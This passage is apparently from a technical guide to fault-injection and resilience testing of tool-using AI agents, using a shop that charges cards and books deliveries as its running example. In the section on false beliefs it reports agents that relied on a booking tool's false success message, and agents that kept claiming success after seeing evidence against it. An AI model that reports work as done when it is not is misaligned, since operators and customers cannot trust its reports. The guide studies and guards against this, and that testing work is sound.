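| Protocol | MCP messages between client and server | The same faults on many tools, without changing the agent or the tools | Tools that don't use MCP, and half-finished work inside a service |
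| Model API | Replies from the language model | Model outages, and cut-off or garbled tool requests | Faults in the outside systems |

*ChaosLLM*, a small 2025 study by Iannillo, wrapped each tool in a layer that could refuse a call, delay it, never answer it or change the result. Iannillo and colleagues later built MCP-Injector, which does this for MCP messages. AgentChaos intercepts the web requests that an agent system sends to its language model. The shop needs an injector at the tool or protocol level for most of its faults, plus a few tests at the model API to simulate a model outage right after the charge.

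When testing writes, the result can depend on whether the injector lets the request through. To simulate a lost reply, the injector must pass the charge to the payment service, wait until the payment has gone through and then discard the reply. When MCP-Injector returns an explicit error or drops a call, the request never reaches the server, and Gupta's injector also returns timeouts without running the tool. An agent that blindly retries does well in such tests because the first write never happened, so the retry doesn't duplicate it. The shop should test timeouts both with and without the payment going through, using the same timeout message in each case.

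Testers can also inject faults below the tools. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a test design for agents that configure networks, injects faults such as packet loss or a program restart, then records whether they leave a change half-finished or duplicated. This is more realistic, but a developer who wants to test what happens when the reply to a particular payment request is lost can do so more easily by injecting the fault at the tool.

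In systems with several agents, the messages between them can fail too. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into these messages. Of the failed runs with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of failure, and this share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing.

### Fixing the fault, its moment and its seed

A fault can affect one call, several in a row, a random share of calls or every call. AgentChaos offers all four patterns, with the run set to three calls and the random chance set to 30% per call. Each pattern tests something different. For example, a single 503 error on the booking call tests whether the harness retries, and a permanent one tests whether the agent stops.

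The tester should time a fault by the step, such as "the first charge", instead of by the call count, such as "the third call". Otherwise, an agent that makes an extra lookup gets the fault on a different step. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) lets the tester tie a fault to a tool, a call number or a pattern in the call's arguments.

A fixed seed makes random faults repeatable. But if the injector draws one random number per call, an extra call shifts every later draw. It is better to compute each draw from the seed, the tool and how many times the agent has called that tool, so that an extra order lookup doesn't change which fault, if any, the injector applies to a later payment call.

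The fault rate per call can understate how many runs are affected. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) gave each eligible tool call a 25% chance of a fault, and about three quarters of the runs had at least one. If faults are independent, a run with five eligible calls has a 76% chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.75^5).

Some planned faults never occur because the agent doesn't make the affected call. This happened in 226 of 1,920 trials in Kraishan's study. The injector should log every fault it delivers, and the developer should report results both for all runs and for those in which the fault occurred. Including all runs keeps the comparison fair, since an agent may avoid a fault by choosing another tool, while the runs in which the fault occurred show how the agent copes with it.

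Testing one fault at a time isn't enough. *VERSE* (2026) inserted 3,868 single faults into runs that had succeeded, and 35.7% of them made the run fail. In a smaller test with three pairs of faults, injecting both at once made 81.0% of runs fail, more than either fault of the pair did alone. For the shop, a natural pair to test is a lost reply to the charge followed by a lagging payment lookup.

### Why clean runs need repeating

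The clean runs should also pass through the injector, with every fault switched off. Iannillo and colleagues ran their tasks without an injector, with an injector that changed nothing, and with one that injected faults. The first two gave similar results, so the injector itself wasn't causing the failures.

Each clean run also needs repeating, because Kraishan's clean runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time. If runs with a fault match a clean run 60% of the time, the fault has lowered the match rate by only about 3 points, but without a second clean run it would seem to have changed 40% of the runs. Of the four faults Kraishan injected, only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. The effects of timeouts, renamed parameters and wrong values were within normal variation.

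How much results vary between runs depends on the tasks and the scoring. In *ContractBench* (2026), 86.6% of the 733 combinations of model and task gave the same score in every run. Two runs can both pass but leave different final states, so identical scores are easier to get than identical states. Most of the variation in scores came from eight tasks in which timing mattered, and a resilience test will have many such tasks.

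An agent can behave differently from run to run even when the injected faults use a fixed random seed. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), the output of hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed did repeat its output exactly.

The test environment can also vary between runs. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code of 71 failed agent runs without calling a model. With the original settings, 42 runs matched the record, and 68 matched when they also reset the random number generator before every step. Much of the gap came from harmless differences in the printed text, but in four cases the text and the verdict matched while the database rows differed. The shop's test copy should therefore start each run from the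 same data, with a fixed clock and fixed random numbers.

### Recording and replaying tool replies

If the shop can't copy a service, it can record the service's replies. AgentCheck, which Mazumder and Lia built, works in three steps:

1. The agent does the task with its real tools, and the software stores each reply under the tool's name, the arguments and the number of the call.
2. The agent does the task again. It gets the stored replies, except that the software changes one of them.
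3. The developer adds a possible fix, such as a retry, and runs the task a third time with the same fault.

Every other call that matches the recording gets the same reply, so it is easier to see what the fault changed. The method works well for reads but poorly for writes. AgentCheck sends any call that isn't in the recording to the real tool, so a second charge would take real money. Replayed writes are also a problem because they change nothing. Mazumder and Lia therefore intend live comparisons for read-only tools or an isolated test system.

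Replays can also help find the step that caused a failure. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the state before a suspected step, replaces the agent's action and lets the agent continue. For comparison, it also replays the original action with a fresh continuation. If runs succeed 60% of the time with the corrected action and 40% with the original, the correction accounts for only 20 percentage points.

### What each measure misses

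No single score covers all three aims of resilience, so the test needs several:

| Measure | Shop example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| End state | The order is paid and booked | A double charge that the agent later refunded |
| Count of effects | The payment service carried out one charge | Whether the agent knows that it did |
| Noticing | The agent wrote that the total looked wrong | Doubts the agent didn't mention, and whether it acted on them |
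| Recovery | The agent completed the order after the fault | Unsafe ways of getting there |
| Added cost | Two extra calls and ten extra seconds | A few runaway runs hidden in the average |
| Truth of the report | "Order closed" only if it is closed | Harm that the agent reports honestly |

The count must come from the outside service, because the agent's own log may lack a write whose reply got lost. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* compared versions of one harness, using recorded model outputs and a separate record of what had happened at the target. In 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, the full version repeated no writes, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117. When the researcher switched off the step that checks after a crash what had happened to a write, the harness couldn't determine the outcome in any of 100 crashes after a write. It still created no duplicates,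 so a test that only counted effects would have missed this failure.

A higher recovery rate does not always mean more completed tasks. On ToolMisuseBench's timeout tasks, a scripted program that repaired its requests recovered from 50% of the faults and a simpler one recovered from none, but both completed 50% of the tasks.

Agents can even succeed by avoiding the tools. When tools in the ChaosLLM tests never responded, every agent that still gave a correct answer had solved the problem without calling the blocked tool. This works for splitting a restaurant bill, but not for charging a card, which requires a tool.

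To work out why an agent believed something false, the developer also has to know what the agent had seen by then. He et al. made a booking tool report success without changing the reservation. The agent relied on the false message in 101 of 141 runs. In only 17 of those 101 runs, it had seen the unchanged reservation before relying on the message. It saw the reservation afterwards in 27 runs and never saw it in the other 57. The usual problem was therefore that the agent did not read the reservation back before relying on the message, and the harness can add that check.

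In their last messages, however, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late no longer claimed that the change had worked, but they had already relied on the change. Of the 17 that saw the evidence early, 14 still claimed success. The shop should therefore check every message that reaches a customer as well as the closing report.

### How far to trust a language model as judge

A program can count charges, but it can't easily tell whether an agent noticed a problem or described it honestly. Many tests use a language model for this. Researchers usually compare its labels with a person's using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

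kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In 85.9% of trials in Kraishan's study, the judge and a person agreed on whether the agent had noticed a problem. Kappa was 0.69, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. With a third category, for agents that noticed an anomaly and explained it away, kappa fell to 0.47, so Kraishan based no conclusions on it.

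AgentCheck's judge agreed with two people about as well as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.69 to 0.87, compared with 0.66 to 0.85). It also gave the same labels when it scored the same runs three times, though it could have been repeating the same mistakes.

Judges are worse at finding where a run went wrong. In *VERSE*, an automated supervisor named the right kind of fault as its first choice in 62.0% of 1,354 runs but found the exact step in only 36.9%. People can find the step reliably if they have precise definitions. In 84 of 86 cases, the three reviewers in He and colleagues' study agreed on the step where the agent first relied on the false information.

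As with data checks, most alarms can be false when the problem is rare. If 2% of the agent's reports are false, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the true ones, nearly three quarters of its flags will be wrong. The shop should use a program to check the reports against outside records for duplicates and false claims of success, and use a judge only for the remaining problems.

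### How many runs are enough

Suppose the shop wants to know whether a new prompt raises the success rate under faults from 70% to 80%. The number of independent runs needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With success rates of 80% and 70%, n = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

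Runs of the same task aren't independent, because a hard task tends to fail every time. If each task runs m times and the results within a task have a correlation of ρ, the number of runs grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8:

| Success rates to tell apart | Independent runs per version | With ten runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 80 | 220 |
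| 80% and 70% | 290 | 810 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 3,050 |

The last column assumes different tasks for each version. If both versions run on the same tasks and the new prompt helps all of them about equally, the differences in difficulty cancel out. The number for 80% and 70% then falls to about 290 × (1 − 0.2), or 230. Using the same tasks therefore makes the test more precise with little extra effort. More tasks are still better than more repeats if the result has to apply to orders the shop hasn't tested.

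Many published comparisons are smaller than this. In Gupta's tests, a plain agent loop recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and a version that also criticised its own work recovered from 35 of 52. The plain loop's recovery rate was 14 points higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 31, so the self-criticism may have made no difference.

Showing that a harm is rare takes even more runs. If 300 independent runs produce no duplicate charge, the true rate could still be about 1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs. Idempotency keys are therefore better evidence of safety than a short record of clean tests, provided the shop has also tested the keys.

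### What the benchmarks found

LIMBO, Loud/Quiet and ToolMaze inject faults too, but other tests cover different parts of the problem:

| Benchmark | Design | Models or programs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosLLM, by Iannillo | 225 runs of five small tasks, all faults lasting the whole run | GPT-4, a smaller GPT-4 model and o3 | 24 wrong answers in 45 runs with slightly altered values |
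| ReliabilityBench, by Gupta | 1,280 runs with faults and reworded instructions | Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | Success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% with rewording |
| AgentChaos | 65 faults at the model API, five agent systems | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Seed 1.8 | Average losses of up to about 49 points |
| ToolMisuseBench, by Sigdel and Baral | 6,800 repeatable simulated tasks with limits on calls and retries | Three scripted programs | Each completed 25% of 1,000 test tasks |
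| AgentCheck, by Mazumder and Lia | 120 scenarios with 12 kinds of fault | Five agents on four models | The best passed 105 and the weakest 77 |
| MCP-Injector, by Iannillo and colleagues | 1,350 runs with realistic MCP faults | gpt-oss 20B and 120B | Average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 |

The drop of almost nine points in ReliabilityBench came from rewording the instructions, so it doesn't measure tolerance of tool faults. When faults affected up to about 20% of tool calls, success fell by 7.5% for the plain loop and 10% for the self-critical version.

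Gupta also reports the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds 90% of the time, this chance is 0.9^k, or 35% for ten attempts. But an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth scores 90% at any k. The second agent is easier for the shop to work with, because a clerk can learn which orders to take over.

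AgentChaos found that cut-off model replies did the most damage, probably because they can look like valid output and therefore fail to trigger a retry. In the project website's figures for one coding benchmark, MapCoder, which passes work along a fixed chain of steps, lost the most with all four models, at 46 to 49 points. The order of the other three agent systems changed from model to model, so these figures don't support the website's claim that the ranking was identical for every model. The tests covered mostly short programming, maths and knowledge questions, so the losses don't transfer directly to an agent that charges cards.

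ToolMisuseBench is useful mainly because its faults are repeatable. The scripted programs completed 25% of tasks on average, but this ranged from about half of the tasks with timeouts or renamed fields to none of those with rate limits or refused permissions. Before using the rate-limit and permission tasks, a developer should check that they can be solved.

In AgentCheck, DeepSeek V4 Pro did best, passing 28 more scenarios than Llama 3.3 70B, which did worst. That difference is probably real, but a gap of a few scenarios is not a good reason to prefer one agent over another, because Llama passed 77 scenarios in the main comparison and 72 in the unmodified baseline of a second test. Every agent was weakest on bad data that arrived without an error, where DeepSeek passed only 29 of 40 scenarios.

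### Whether larger models tolerate faults better

The MCP-Injector study, published in October 2026, compared two sizes of the same open model. Each ran 25 tasks with three seeds, in three agent frameworks and under three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. The mix of faults followed the problems reported in public MCP projects.

When faults were injected, the 120B model didn't keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the 20B model. It also completed 91.1% of runs with faults, compared with 95.6% for the 20B model, though chance could explain that gap. So developers can't assume that a larger model will make an agent resilient.

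But the study doesn't rule out a large effect of model size in either direction. The estimated difference in the share of the score kept was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. The two models scored about the same without faults (8.37 and 8.13), so these tasks were unlikely to reveal any advantage of the larger model. The larger model also received more faults per run (4.6 against 3.9).

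Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent rather than permanent, so the study provides almost no evidence about retries. In LIMBO, by contrast, the strongest models created no duplicates after several kinds of ambiguous error, while weaker models often created them. The stronger and weaker models differ in much more than size, so the two studies' results are compatible.

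The scores came from a language model that sometimes rewarded unsupported answers. One agent did every unit conversion from memory and got 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. In 12.2% of the runs with faults enabled, no fault occurred, often because the agent called no tools. Excluding those runs raises the average loss from 60% to 67%.

The choice of framework may matter more than model size. LangChain's score fell about 0.9 points less than that of MCP-Bench's own planning loop, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and the planning loop also received far more faults. Testing a different framework is still worthwhile before paying for a larger model.

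### Testing agents that work at the same time

Ordinary benchmarks rarely create conflicts between agents. *CatchBench* (2026) searched 660 runs of τ-bench for places where an outdated value could cause a fault. It found only 16, in 6 of the runs, because other parties rarely changed a value the agent had read. Developers therefore need pairs of tasks that use the same data, like the ten pairs used to test CoAgent.

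For each pair, the developer writes down invariants, conditions that must hold whatever the agents do. Some examples for the shop are:

- The status is "paid" only if the payment service has a payment for the order.
- Refunds never exceed charges.
- Each order has at most one active booking.
- Items sold plus items in stock equal the number at the start.

Invariants catch many conflicts but not all, so the test should also compare the result with what the agents produce when they run one after another, in each order. Suppose a customer has €20 of store credit. One agent adds €10, and another adds a 10% bonus to the balance. If the €10 is added first, the balance is (20 + 10) × 1.1 = €33. If the bonus is added first, it is 20 × 1.1 + 10 = €32. Both are acceptable, but any other balance means the agents interfered with each other.

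Each agent reads the balance once and writes it once. These four calls can happen in six orders:

| Order of calls | Final balance | Matches a serial order? |
|---|---|---|
| Both calls of agent 1, then both of agent 2 | €33 | Yes |
| Both calls of agent 2, then both of agent 1 | €32 | Yes |
| Both read, then agent 1 writes before agent 2 (two orders) | €22 | No |
| Both read, then agent 2 writes before agent 1 (two orders) | €30 | No |

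If the test just starts both agents, it may never produce any of the four bad orders. The injector can force them by holding back calls, for example by delaying agent 1's write until agent 2 has read and written the balance. The developer should turn off or extend timeouts during this test so that the delay doesn't cause a separate fault. If a lock prevents the forced order, the harness has passed that case, and the injector should release the call instead of waiting forever.

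The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of calls, and two agents making ten calls each already have 184,756. Most of these orders give the same result because the calls touch different data, so the test needs to vary only the order of calls that touch the same record. Software testers have long used this approach, for example with CHESS, a tool that tests a program under the possible timings of its parallel parts.

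With n agents, there are n! serial orders to compare: 6 for three agents and 120 for five. A complete comparison is therefore practical only for groups of two or three. Agents also vary between runs, so the developer should repeat each serial order and collect every acceptable result. Where free text differs, the comparison should cover only the fields that matter, such as the balance, the address and the number of bookings.

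The same method works for changes made by people. A script can correct the address as a clerk would, and the injector can time the correction to come right after the agent reads the order, just before it makes the booking, or just after.

### Controlled trials in the live shop

A test copy never matches the live system completely. Its lookups may lag less, and its carrier may return cleaner errors. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes chaos engineering as injecting faults into live systems to test a specific claim about their resilience. For instance, Netflix used a program called ChaosMonkey to shut down servers at random and check that the system started new ones.

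AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running fault-injection experiments at least monthly. Each scenario should have written criteria for which fallback must start, how much worse the service may become and how fast it must recover. For the shop, a first trial might look like this:

| Part of the trial | Choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | If bookings fail for two minutes, every order is booked once or goes to a clerk |
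| Fault | The harness rejects booking requests before they leave the shop |
| Scope | 50 orders under €100, on a weekday morning with two clerks ready |
| Stop conditions | Any duplicate booking or charge, any false "order closed", or more than ten orders waiting for a clerk |
| Pass criteria | No duplicates, no false reports, and every order settled within 30 minutes |

The fault in this trial is fairly safe because the rejected requests never reach the carrier. Losing the reply to a real charge is much riskier, so the shop should test that with the payment company's test accounts. The program that checks the stop conditions should run outside the agent and be able to switch off the fault without it. The program should also switch off the fault when the planned time is up, even if it loses contact with the developer.

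The earlier tests help to decide how many orders to risk. Suppose the agent created no duplicate charges in 300 test runs with failed bookings. The true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Over 50 live orders, that would be an average of up to 0.5 duplicate charges, or €50 if each one costs the shop €100. If that is too much, the shop needs to run more tests first or use fewer orders in the trial.

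Even with a 5% failure rate, all 50 orders in a live trial would succeed about 8% of the time, so a trial without failures doesn't prove that the rate is low. A live trial is better at revealing setup mistakes, such as an alert that goes to a former employee or a retry setting that exists only in the test copy. When the trial ends, the harness should run the closing check on all 50 orders, including those that seemed to go well.
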